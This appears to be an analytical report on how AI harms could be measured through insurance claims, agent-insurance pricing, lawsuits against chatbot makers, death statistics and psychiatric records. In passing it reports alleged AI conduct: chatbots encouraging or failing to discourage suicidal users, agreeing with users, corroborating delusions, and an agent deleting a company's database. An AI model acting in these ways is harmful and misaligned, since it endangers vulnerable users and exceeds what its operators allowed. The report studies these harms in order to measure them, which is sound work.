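Because insurers publish so few counts, reports about AI losses tend to rely on surveys. *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (Souter, 2026) covered one of the best known, which Gallagher released in February 2026. Gallagher surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders and, for the first time, asked people in the insurance industry about AI risks. A fifth of the insurance respondents said their clients had "experienced economic losses and/or made insurance claims due to AI-related risks". Gallagher's article doesn't state how many insurance respondents there were.

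The share of clients who had a loss could be far lower than a fifth. If each respondent dealt with 200 clients and one client in 900 had an AI-related loss, about a fifth of respondents would know of at least one. With 20 clients each, the same result would require losses at one client in 90. The wording also includes losses that nobody claimed for, and "AI-related risks" could include anything from a wrong answer to a deepfake fraud. Several people at the same insurer might also have remembered the same case.

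Among the respondents who knew of losses, just over half said that insurance had covered the losses in full, 44% said in part, and 3% said not at all. The share of all AI losses that insurance doesn't cover is probably far higher than 3%, because people who work in insurance mostly hear about losses that somebody hopes to insure. They would rarely hear about a client who overpaid $900 in tax.

The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in mid-2025 because, according to ANZIIF's *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026), credible underwriting and claims data did not exist. It asked for opinions about four scenarios, including one in which AI gives a client bad professional advice that causes a loss. The answers show which losses insurers worry about, but not how often those losses happen.

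In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, a "significant portion" of businesses reported receiving inaccurate or misleading output from generative AI. This supports the idea that many errors never reach an insurer, although employees may have corrected some of them before they caused a loss.

News coverage can blur these differences. The headline of a German news agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Allianz*, states that AI-related losses are growing rapidly. Allianz's announcement gives growth figures for incidents and lawsuits, but no comparable series for claims. The table shows what several often-quoted figures measure.

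| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 453 AI incidents in 2025, up from 179 in 2023 | Entries in an MIT tracker that draws on the AI Incident Database |
| One in five insurance respondents | People who knew of at least one client's loss or claim |
| 86% of 250 specialists in directors' and officers' insurance | People who expect AI claims to have a major impact |
| $893 million in 2025 | The FBI's figure for what AI-related cybercrime cost Americans |

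None of these is a count of insurance claims.

### Pricing agents without a claims history

Researchers trying to price insurance for AI agents have the same problem. Xu and colleagues state that "closed AI-agent claim histories do not yet exist". A closed claim is one that the insurer has finished paying or has rejected, so its final cost is known.

Their method uses an agent's *trace*, the log of its actions, to estimate how much an insurer should expect to pay for one task:

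expected payment = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is a score for how clearly the loss can be tied to the agent's actions, and ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the most the policy will pay. The last term, marked E for "expected", is the average amount left after applying the deductible and the limit.

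Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing a $40,000 loss, v is 0.8, and the policy has a $5,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit. If the customer bears 10% of the loss above the deductible, the insurer's expected payment is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $35,000 = $252. An $80,000 loss would raise it to $540. The price therefore depends heavily on the size of the loss, S, for which there is the least evidence.

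Xu and colleagues set these loss sizes using scenarios and 31 public cases. They then tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real logs from coding agents. In the simulation, charging every customer of the same product the same price gave an average pricing error of $17,700, and the method reduced it to $569. But the researchers calculated the correct prices from their own rules for assigning losses, so the result doesn't show that an insurer's error would be close to $569.

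Experts reviewed 300 of the labels that these rules produced and accepted 295 unchanged. Xu and colleagues say this supports the labels but not the dollar amounts, and they call the lack of insurers' claims the strongest threat to the validity of their results. Public cases also tend to be dramatic, such as an agent deleting a company's database, so estimates based on them are a poor guide to what a $900 tax error costs an insurer.

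### Does the calm mean that harm is low?

The small number of confirmed claims offers little reassurance, because insurers are unlikely to recognise AI losses. In the invented figures for accounting mistakes, only 42 of 10,000 harms became covered claims with a cause code that mentioned AI, an average of less than one for each of 50 insurers. If agents caused twice as much harm, there would be 84 such claims, still fewer than two per insurer. No single insurer could tell the difference, so insurers would be almost as likely to be unconcerned at the higher level of harm as at the lower one.

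The small number of AI claims so far is a little more surprising given how widely AI is used. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, cites a McKinsey finding that 88% of organisations regularly use AI. But that figure would include organisations that only use AI to summarise meetings, so it overstates how many let agents take actions that could lead to a claim.

Total claims provide somewhat better evidence against very large harm, because they don't depend on anyone recognising that AI was involved. If a fifth of accounting firms used agents and those agents doubled their claims, the total would rise by 20%. Insurers would probably notice that once the claims arrived, which can take years, and none appears to have reported an unexplained jump of that size. If the agents raised those firms' claims by only 20%, the total would rise by 4%, which ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide.

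Michael Daum, who runs Allianz Commercial's centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". AI may well have played a part in many more claims, but the number of these unconfirmed cases is no better measured than the harm. AI can also play a part in a loss without adding to the total. For example, a criminal who uses AI to write a phishing email might have sent a slightly worse one without it. Allianz and Gallagher sell insurance or advice about it, so they benefit when businesses worry about AI, though that doesn't make them wrong.

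On this evidence, weak measurement and low harm explain the scarcity of AI claims in insurers' records equally well. An insurer could begin to distinguish them without waiting for a new claims code. It could take a random sample of recent professional liability claims, ask each policyholder whether an AI agent did the work that went wrong, and ask the same firms whether they used agents at all. It could then compare agent use among the firms that claimed with use among all its policyholders.

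If 20% of policyholders used agents and users made 20% more claims than non-users, about 23% of the firms that claimed would be users. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take roughly 1,300 claims, assuming the insurer knew the 20% figure exactly. A large insurer could collect that many claims in a few months, but policyholders might hesitate to admit using an agent if they thought the insurer would exclude AI from their next policy.

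## What can product liability lawsuits reveal?

Someone who sues an AI company has to name the product from the start and explain how it allegedly caused the harm, whereas a claims handler can settle a claim without learning whether AI caused the loss. The explanation goes in the complaint, which the public can usually read. If the client who overpaid $900 in tax sued the company behind the accountant's agent, the client would have to explain in the complaint how the agent missed the deduction.

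Lawyers who work for a share of the award would turn down a $900 case, and they need a legal argument that a judge might accept even when the loss is large. A complaint also contains only one side's account, and many cases settle before a court tests it.

### What the lawsuit counts include

The most widely quoted count of lawsuits comes from Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, which produced it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, a seller of AI liability cover. The Royal Gazette reports that they found US litigation related to generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), the total since 2020 passed 700 lawsuits, and filings rose 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025.

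If the 978% refers to suits filed per year, these figures imply roughly 30 suits in 2021 and 350 in 2025. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022, so the definition of a generative AI suit must be fairly broad.

Patent cases made up 11.9% of the total, copyright cases 11.2% and "personal injury" cases 10.2%. The last label is misleading, because here it covers privacy violations and misuse of personal data. None of the three percentages shows how many people AI injured or how many firms lost money because of its mistakes.

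J.S. Held, a consulting firm that tracks AI disputes, gives copyright a much larger role than Gallagher Re's 11.2% in the title of its July announcement, *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026). The two firms presumably define an AI case differently. Carolino (2026) reported in *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* that by October J.S. Held saw a shift from suits about how companies build AI systems to suits about how the systems behave in use.

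Also in October, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) described a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that deploy AI barely appeared in the study, though those are the firms where a bookkeeping agent would make its mistakes.

Copyright suits are almost useless for detecting diffuse harm because most concern how a developer obtained its training data. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in 2025 was the largest in history, according to Tufts Now, but it doesn't show how often Anthropic's models make costly errors.

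The most detailed breakdown covers judges' written opinions. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) examined 559 US federal opinions issued up to April 2026 in which AI played a role. In 217 of them, AI was only a tool in the legal process, as when someone filed a document written by a chatbot. The table covers the other 342.

| Subject of the dispute | Opinions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 39% |
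| Consumer protection | 86 | 25% |
| Data protection | 43 | 13% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 11% |
| Discrimination and bias | 22 | 6% |
| Competition | 18 | 5% |

Even the "harmful conduct" category isn't limited to injuries from AI. It includes a dispute in which one company accused another of using its AI service without paying. The "consumer protection" category combines claims by customers who say a product misled them with claims by investors who say a company exaggerated what its AI could do.

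Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database. Discrimination and unequal performance account for about 15% of the incidents, compared with 6% of the opinions. More than a quarter of the incidents involve safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems, for which the researchers found no clear legal counterpart. A plaintiff has to fit the harm into an existing legal category, which isn't possible for some harms.

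The search left out state courts, where families have filed most of the best-known suits over chatbots. It would also miss any suit that ended before a judge wrote an opinion.

None of these counts has a suitable denominator. Trout and colleagues found that lawsuits over frontier AI roughly tripled while business spending on access to AI models grew about 25-fold. Suits per dollar therefore fell by almost 90%, but most of the suits are about copying or consumer chatbots, while most of the spending is on business software.

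### The suits against chatbot makers

In October 2024, two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed what they call the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company, over a chatbot made by Character.AI. In November 2025 they filed seven suits against OpenAI on a single day, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven people had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025).

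San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought 12 such suits together in February 2026. Under this procedure, which California calls coordination, one judge handles the questions the cases share, but each plaintiff keeps a separate case. OpenAI supported coordination, and the plaintiffs in two of the suits opposed it.

In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). Coordinating the suits does not decide whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the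 company from *strict liability*, the rule that even a careful manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product.

Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed seven other suits in federal court in April, according to Michigan Public (2026). They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account but failed to alert the authorities. More suits over the same shooting followed in September.

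On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted 13 new complaints against the company in two days. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Their examples include suicide and dangerous medical advice, but also poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

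These state suits may be the best legal route for small, scattered harms. An attorney general doesn't need to find a client whose loss is large enough to cover a lawyer's fees, so a state could sue over thousands of $900 tax errors. Its suit could even include lost skills, which almost never appear in insurance claims or private lawsuits. But a state can illustrate its case with a few examples, so its complaint may give little evidence of how common each harm is.

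### What transcripts and internal documents add

Chat transcripts can show how a conversation developed, unlike a death certificate or an insurance claim. In one of the newest cases, a Lebanese father alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of his 15-year-old son, who first used it for schoolwork. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father says the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. The complaint alleges that the chatbot introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted and kept talking after the boy mentioned suicide.

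A transcript like this suggests how harm could happen, but the 32 mentions are hard to interpret without a comparison. Other teenagers who asked about Stoic philosophy may have seen the same words just as often and come to no harm, so an analyst would need their conversations too.

Courts can sometimes supply that kind of material through *discovery*, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant documents and data. In January 2026, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversation logs in a group of copyright cases, according to Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs in suits against AI companies. If the sample were random and one conversation in 10,000 contained a particular kind of dangerous reply, the sample would include about 2,000 examples, enough to estimate the frequency to within about 4%.

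This would only measure how often replies are dangerous, however, because anonymous logs don't show what happened to the users afterwards. The plaintiffs also wanted the logs so they could search for copied text, and courts often restrict who may read such material and for what purpose.

Lawsuits can reveal what a company knew, because a court can order it to produce internal documents. The September suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that officials responsible for OpenAI's public relations overruled its safety team, which had recommended referring the shooter's account to the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. Company messages from the time might settle the matter.

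Discovery in the rofecoxib litigation helped expose missing data in a published trial. The paper comparing the drug with naproxen reported 17 heart attacks among rofecoxib patients, but there had been 20. The New England Journal of Medicine's editors disclosed the omission in December 2005, after seeing an internal memo that lawyers had obtained by subpoena. The memo showed that at least two authors had known about the three extra cases months before publication, which insurance claims could not have revealed.

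### Why filings come in waves

The number of suits filed in a month depends heavily on how lawyers organize their filings. Seven of the first 12 coordinated cases against OpenAI were filed on the same day because two legal groups had prepared them together. The eight state suits filed in October share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages.

One event can also lead to several suits. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits over a man who killed his mother and then himself, one brought by his estate in federal court and the other by hers in state court. Together with the state suits from one legal campaign and the first seven suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, that makes 17 filings from only three sources. A single class action, by contrast, can represent millions of people. An analyst who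 treated every filing as an independent event would be far too confident about any trend.

Publicity has a particularly large effect on the number of lawsuits. When Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, it faced a few hundred lawsuits over the drug. By November 2007, when it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of them, it faced about 27,000. New use can't explain the increase, because the drug had been off the market for three years. Many of the plaintiffs had probably suffered real harm, but the withdrawal, the news coverage and lawyers' advertisements gave them a reason to connect an old heart attack with the drug. Anyone who used filing dates to estimate when the harm occurred would wrongly conclude that it peaked after the withdrawal.

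A court ruling can similarly change how many suits are filed. A lawyer who must spend $150,000 preparing a case, and would receive a third of a $1.5 million award, breaks even if the chance of winning is 30%. If the judge in San Francisco ruled that ChatGPT was a product, and the ruling raised the chance of winning a typical case from 20% to 40%, many cases that lawyers had turned down would become worth filing. Suits could multiply within months even if ChatGPT harmed no more people than before. A ruling that it was a service could reduce filings just as quickly.

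Similar claims are before courts in nine states, and the rulings may conflict. If they do, private plaintiffs would have a reason to file where the law favours them, so the number of filings in each state would partly reflect differences in the law.

### Cases that never reach a public courtroom

Many contracts require customers to take disputes to *arbitration*, a private process in which a paid arbitrator decides instead of a judge. Yu and Hutson found that companies repeatedly use such clauses to move AI disputes out of court. But Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' competition claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. People who never agreed to a contract, such as the victims of a shooting, can generally sue in court. Public cases may therefore overrepresent harm to bystanders relative to harm to customers.

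A business harmed by an AI agent may have little reason to sue the vendor, because the contract limits what it can recover. Risk & Insurance reports that AI vendors' standard terms usually cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If a firm with 20 employees paid the median amount Ramp found, $15.70 per employee per month, that cap would limit its recovery to less than $3,800, even if the agent had cost it $100,000. Few lawyers would take that case for a share of the award.

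Judges also dismiss cases without deciding whether AI did any harm. Yu and Hutson describe defendants who argue that the plaintiff has no concrete injury, or that their recommendation algorithms fall under a US law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts. A dismissal on either ground isn't evidence that the system was safe.

Even after a suit is filed, a confidential settlement can keep evidence from the public. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several families' suits, including the one filed in October 2024, without disclosing the terms. The complaints are still public, but when a case settles before trial, no jury weighs the evidence, and documents from discovery may never become public. An analyst can count such a case as filed but can't tell whether the allegations were true.

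### Turning a complaint into a test

These gaps make it impossible to calculate a rate of harm from the 33 coordinated suits. If ChatGPT caused the harm in all of them, the total number of injuries would be 66 if half of the people with such injuries sued, and about 2,160 if 1.53% did, the share Localio and colleagues found among negligently injured hospital patients in New York. If ChatGPT caused the harm in none of them, the suits would provide no evidence of any injuries. Knowing exactly how many people use ChatGPT wouldn't narrow that range.

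The suits are more useful for suggesting what to look for. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Researchers could test whether this happens more widely by checking whether patients who had asked a chatbot about their symptoms reached hospital later, or in worse condition, than similar patients who hadn't. The complaint alone can't show that such delays are common, or even that the pastor's account is true.

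In their request to coordinate the first eight suits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs blame specific features, such as a memory that stores personal details between conversations, a human-like manner, and a tendency to agree with the user. They also say that the cases involve the same product and "even version". OpenAI could compare users who had the memory feature switched on with those who didn't, or look for a change in dangerous conversations on the date it replaced the model.

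Several complaints blame the same features, but that isn't strong evidence that the features are dangerous. The same two legal groups brought seven of the eight suits, so the complaints may be similar only because the same people wrote them. If lawyers who had never worked together found the same pattern in their own clients' transcripts, that would be a much better reason to run the test.

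## Could death and health records show harm from chatbots?

Death registries include people whose families never contacted a lawyer. If chatbots have contributed to more suicides than the 33 coordinated suits allege, the extra deaths are in the official statistics, among roughly 49,000 other suicides a year. To detect them, an analyst would have to estimate how many people would have died by suicide without chatbots.

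### How actuaries predict deaths

A *mortality table* lists the probability that a person of each age will die within a year. Actuaries calculate each probability by dividing the number of deaths at that age in recent years by the number of people who were that age.

A life insurer uses the table to predict its claims. Suppose it covers 200,000 people aged 35 to 44 and 100,000 aged 45 to 54. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives 2025 death rates of 204.4 and 380.7 per 100,000 for these age groups. At those rates, the insurer would expect 409 + 381 = 790 deaths in a year. If 830 people died, the *actual-to-expected ratio* would be 830 / 790, or 105%. The extra 40 deaths are only 1.4 standard deviations above the expected number, so chance could explain them. In practice, insurers prefer tables based on insured people, who tend to be healthier than average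 because insurers screen applicants.

*Excess mortality* applies the same idea to a whole population. It is the number of deaths above the number predicted from earlier years, adjusted for age and trend. For example, 66.9 of every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 24 died in 2024. At that rate, about 30,100 would have died in 2025, but the provisional count was 27,750, or 92% of the expected number. Fitting a trend to several earlier years would give a more careful estimate. If the death rate had already been falling, the expected number would be lower and the gap smaller.

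Age adjustment matters because populations get older. Total US deaths rose by about 22,000 in 2025, yet the age-adjusted death rate fell 4.6%, to the lowest on record. Some of that fall may come from the population estimates. Ahmad and colleagues note that the Census Bureau changed its method between 2024 and 2025. The death rates they report imply that the number of Americans aged 85 and over grew by 9% in one year, which is implausibly fast.

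A mortality table gives a baseline of expected deaths. To detect harm, an analyst also needs data on later deaths and a rule for how large a gap should raise an alarm. A table can hide a harm that began before its data were collected. If chatbots had added 1% to suicides every year since 2023, a table based on 2023 to 2026 would include those deaths in the expected number. The ratio of actual to expected suicides in 2027 would then be 100%, as if chatbots had no effect.

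### Looking for 490 extra suicides

The US had 48,824 suicides in 2024, the latest year with a final count, according to the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026). The first full provisional count for 2025 was slightly lower, at 48,789. By September 2026, more death records had arrived, and *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reported nearly 250 more suicides in 2025 than in 2024.

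Suppose chatbots raise the risk of suicide by 10% among a tenth of the people at risk. By the dilution formula, total suicides rise by 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or about 490 deaths a year.

Chance alone would not hide a rise of that size. The standard deviation of a count of 49,000 is about 221, so 490 extra deaths are 2.2 standard deviations. An analyst who knew the baseline exactly would have about a 60% chance of detecting them. But the analyst would have to count suicides separately, because 490 deaths are only 0.016% of deaths from all causes. A single life insurer would have too few cases. With a million customers at average risk, it would expect 144 suicides a year, and chatbots would add one or two.

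The harder problem is estimating the baseline, because suicide rates change for many reasons. The US National Institute of Mental Health reports 49,316 suicides in 2023. The count fell by 492 the next year, almost exactly the number that chatbots would add in this example. If chatbots had added 490 deaths in 2024, the count would have fallen about twice as much without them, and nobody could tell from the totals.

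KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026) suggests several possible reasons for the fall, including a national crisis line that opened in July 2022, wider access to benefits and the end of the pandemic. Firearm suicides, however, rose by about 6,000 between 2014 and 2024. That is an average of 600 a year, which is more than the chatbot effect in the example. KFF also warns that officials may record some suicides as accidental overdoses.

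The table compares the average yearly change in the suicide rate from 2014 to 2024 with the change that chance alone would typically produce. The actual changes come from the American Association of Suicidology's rates, and the chance figures assume that suicides follow a Poisson distribution.

| Age group | Suicides in 2024 | Average yearly change from chance alone | Actual average yearly change | Largest yearly change |
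|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 5,915 | 1.5% | 5.0% | −10.5% (2022) |
| 45–64 | 15,426 | 0.9% | 3.2% | −10.8% (2020) |
| 65 and over | 10,482 | 1.1% | 2.7% | +5.5% (2021) |
| All ages | 48,824 | 0.5% | 2.4% | +4.3% (2017) |

The overall rate changed by more than 1% in nine of the ten years. An analyst who used the previous year's rate as the baseline would need a rise of about 7%, or 3,600 extra deaths, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a tenth of the people at risk used chatbots, the users' risk would have to rise by more than 70% to produce that many extra deaths.

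Harm from chatbots would be hard to detect in death records even among young people, who are more likely to confide in them. The University of Michigan's Eisenberg Family Depression Center cites data from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. If a fifth of people at risk aged 15 to 24 used chatbots, a 10% higher risk among those users would add 2%, or 118 deaths. But that age group's rate changes by 5% in an average year. Its largest change was a fall in 2022, nearly all of which came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

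Suicide rates also change sharply among people who probably use chatbots less. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) reports that the rate for women aged 75 and over rose 11%, from 4.6 to 5.1 per 100,000, while the rate for men of the same age fell 7%.

Suicide totals are evidence against a very large harm. If half of the young people at risk used chatbots, and chatbots doubled their users' risk, suicides in that group would rise by 50%. But according to the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, the suicide rate among people aged 15 to 34 fell 4% between 2023 and 2024, while chatbots were spreading quickly.

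### What OpenAI's 0.15% measures

OpenAI can see conversations that death registries don't record. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.3 million people a week, based on the roughly 850 million weekly users ChatGPT had by December 2025.

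The figure measures how many users show signs of distress, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made any of them worse. About 2.9 million Americans aged 12 and over reported a suicide attempt in 2024, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. The share would be well above zero even if ChatGPT talked every one of them out of suicide. It could also rise because ChatGPT became more helpful and more people in crisis turned to it.

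The estimate is also uncertain because the signs OpenAI is looking for are rare. Suppose 0.05% of users really show these signs, and OpenAI's software catches 90% of those users but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 others. It would flag about 0.145% of all users, close to the published figure, and more than two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

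### From distress to harmful replies

To get closer to measuring harm, an analyst needs to know how the chatbot replied. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate this in their case study of self-harm. They asked in how many conversations per calendar year US users will seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system will "encourage, or fail to discourage" those thoughts or acts.

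They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of those users had a relevant conversation each week, as OpenAI reported for ChatGPT. That gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

They then multiplied each month's relevant conversations by the share of undesired replies. Using OpenAI's test results, they put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave them totals of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harmful share of relevant conversations fell from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025.

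Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in classifying this trend as "mitigating". In their simulation, 31.6% of draws were unclassifiable and 9.8% were "escalating".

The absolute numbers are probably too high. OpenAI measured undesired replies in deliberately difficult tests, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The direction of the trend is more believable, because OpenAI also estimated a 65% fall in undesired replies in recent real conversations after its October update. Even so, clinicians who judged the replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

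Comparing whole years also hides what happened within 2025. With 243 million weekly users and 8% undesired replies, December would have had about 130,000 harmful conversations, compared with a monthly average of about 330,000 for the year. By this method, harmful conversations were rising from year to year but had dropped steeply by December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

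To find out how many of these conversations led to an injury, researchers would need records of what happened to the users.

### Searching psychiatric notes

Researchers in Denmark, including the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched psychiatric staff's notes on patients for mentions of chatbots. The study, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, covered 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025.

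The researchers searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note independently, then discussed their disagreements. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use.

Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The remaining patients had problems such as mania, obsessions or depression. The researchers could not describe individual cases for privacy reasons, but according to the notes, some patients had used chatbots to look for suicide methods or to count calories.

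The 38 cases don't give a rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the notes mention chatbots for only one patient in 428. If 10% of the patients had used a chatbot, the notes would have recorded about one user in 43. Chatbot use is probably common among people receiving treatment. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that, in a survey of more than 1,200 American psychologists, 35% had patients who used AI as an extra therapist.

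Staff are also more likely to record something strange, such as a patient who thinks a chatbot is sending secret messages, than a patient who asks a chatbot for help with homework. Mentions of harmful use became more common over time, but Aarhus University reports that part of the increase may reflect greater awareness among staff.

The study can't show what would have happened to these patients without chatbots. Someone developing psychosis may build a delusion around whatever is part of their daily life, and people had delusions about radio and television long before ChatGPT. Østergaard still argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. His warning may well be sensible as a precaution, but 38 cases without a comparison group are weak evidence that chatbots caused the illness.

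A 2026 case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, shows how hard it is to assign a cause even with a full medical history. The clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour and treatment, but not the main cause of the psychosis. They suggest that doctors ask patients which models they use, for what purpose and how often. If doctors did this routinely, medical notes would contain the usage data that the Danish researchers lacked.

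### Is there a medical code for AI?

No diagnosis or death-certificate code in routine use appears to record chatbot involvement. US statistics define suicide using International Classification of Diseases codes X60 to X84, Y87.0 and U03. Most of these codes identify the method, but none shows whether the person had been talking to a chatbot.

American death certificates have a space for describing how an injury happened, so a medical examiner could mention ChatGPT there. Researchers could then search the text, as the Danish team searched psychiatric notes. But the examiner would first need a reason to look for the conversations, and would then have to find them, often on a locked phone.

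A new code would have the same weakness, because doctors and medical examiners would use it mainly when they already suspected a chatbot. Publicity alone could increase the number of recorded cases, as with reports about rofecoxib.

### When chatbots help

The Danish notes also describe 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, such as learning about their illness, talking through their problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Comparing the 32 with the 38 whose use may have harmed them can't show whether chatbots help more patients than they harm, because staff may be more likely to record one kind of use than the other.

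Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. That doesn't prove that the tools work, but KFF describes continuing gaps in access to treatment, and without a chatbot some users might get no help at all.

Death totals, like claim totals, show only the net effect. If chatbots raised the risk of death by 10% for a tenth of the people at risk and lowered it by 5% for another fifth, the total would not change. A regulator that wanted to protect the first group without harming the second would need to know which users or conversations were dangerous.

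### The strongest feasible study

One approach is to compare records from before and after a company changes its model. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 to improve replies to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). If undesired replies had been causing suicide attempts, attempts should have fallen afterwards.

Hospital visits would be a better outcome to study than deaths. In *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 13,889 visits a month for suspected suicide attempts at 3,184 American facilities in 2025. That is more than three times the monthly number of suicides in the whole country, and most of the data arrive within 24 hours.

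If undesired replies had been raising visits by 1% and the update removed 65% of that effect, visits would fall by about 0.65%. With three months of data on each side of the update, researchers would have about a 15% chance of detecting the fall. A year on each side would raise the chance to just under 50%, but OpenAI would probably have changed the model again by then.

Even these figures hold only if nothing else changed. But visits for suspected suicide attempts among people aged 12 to 17 rose from 73.3 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2024 to 78.9 in 2025, an increase of almost 8%. The number of visits for suspected attempts rose by only about 2%, so most of the increase in the rate came from a fall in other emergency visits. Teenagers' visits also vary with the school year, so October would differ from August even without an update.

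A study that linked individuals' chatbot use to their health records would be much stronger. Researchers could recruit psychiatric patients, who have a higher risk than the general population, and ask permission to see their hospital records and chat histories. ChatGPT users can export their conversations, so the study might not need OpenAI's help.

Suppose 5% of these patients would normally go to hospital after a suicide attempt each year. To detect a 10% higher risk with 80% power, the researchers would need to follow about 31,000 chatbot users and 31,000 non-users for a year. Recruiting that many would be difficult, given that the Danish study covered only 54,000 patients in nearly three years. Detecting a doubling of the risk would take fewer than 1,000 people in total.

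A 10% difference could still arise because patients use chatbots more when they feel worse, or because patients who agree to share their conversations differ from those who refuse. A doubling would be harder to explain in these ways, especially if it appeared only after certain kinds of chatbot reply.

Random assignment would solve most of this problem. A developer that was unsure whether a new safety feature worked could give it to a random half of the consenting patients first. But if undesired replies raised the risk by 10% and the feature removed 65% of them, a trial with 31,000 patients in each group would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the benefit in a year. The trial would also be hard to justify ethically if the developer already had good evidence that the feature made conversations safer.

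The linked study could therefore probably detect or rule out a doubling of the risk among psychiatric patients, but probably not settle whether chatbots raise it by 10%. Researchers could start with a smaller version, in which clinics ask every new patient about chatbot use and record the answer in a fixed format. With a few thousand patients, they could check whether heavy users have more hospital visits, and use the result to decide whether the larger study is worth its cost.

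## How long would a signal take to appear?

A study that followed psychiatric patients for a year could report its results soon afterwards. An analyst relying on insurance claims would have to wait much longer, because somebody first has to discover the harm and file a claim, then the insurer has to settle it, and then somebody has to combine it with other claims and publish the total.

### From a mistake to a published figure

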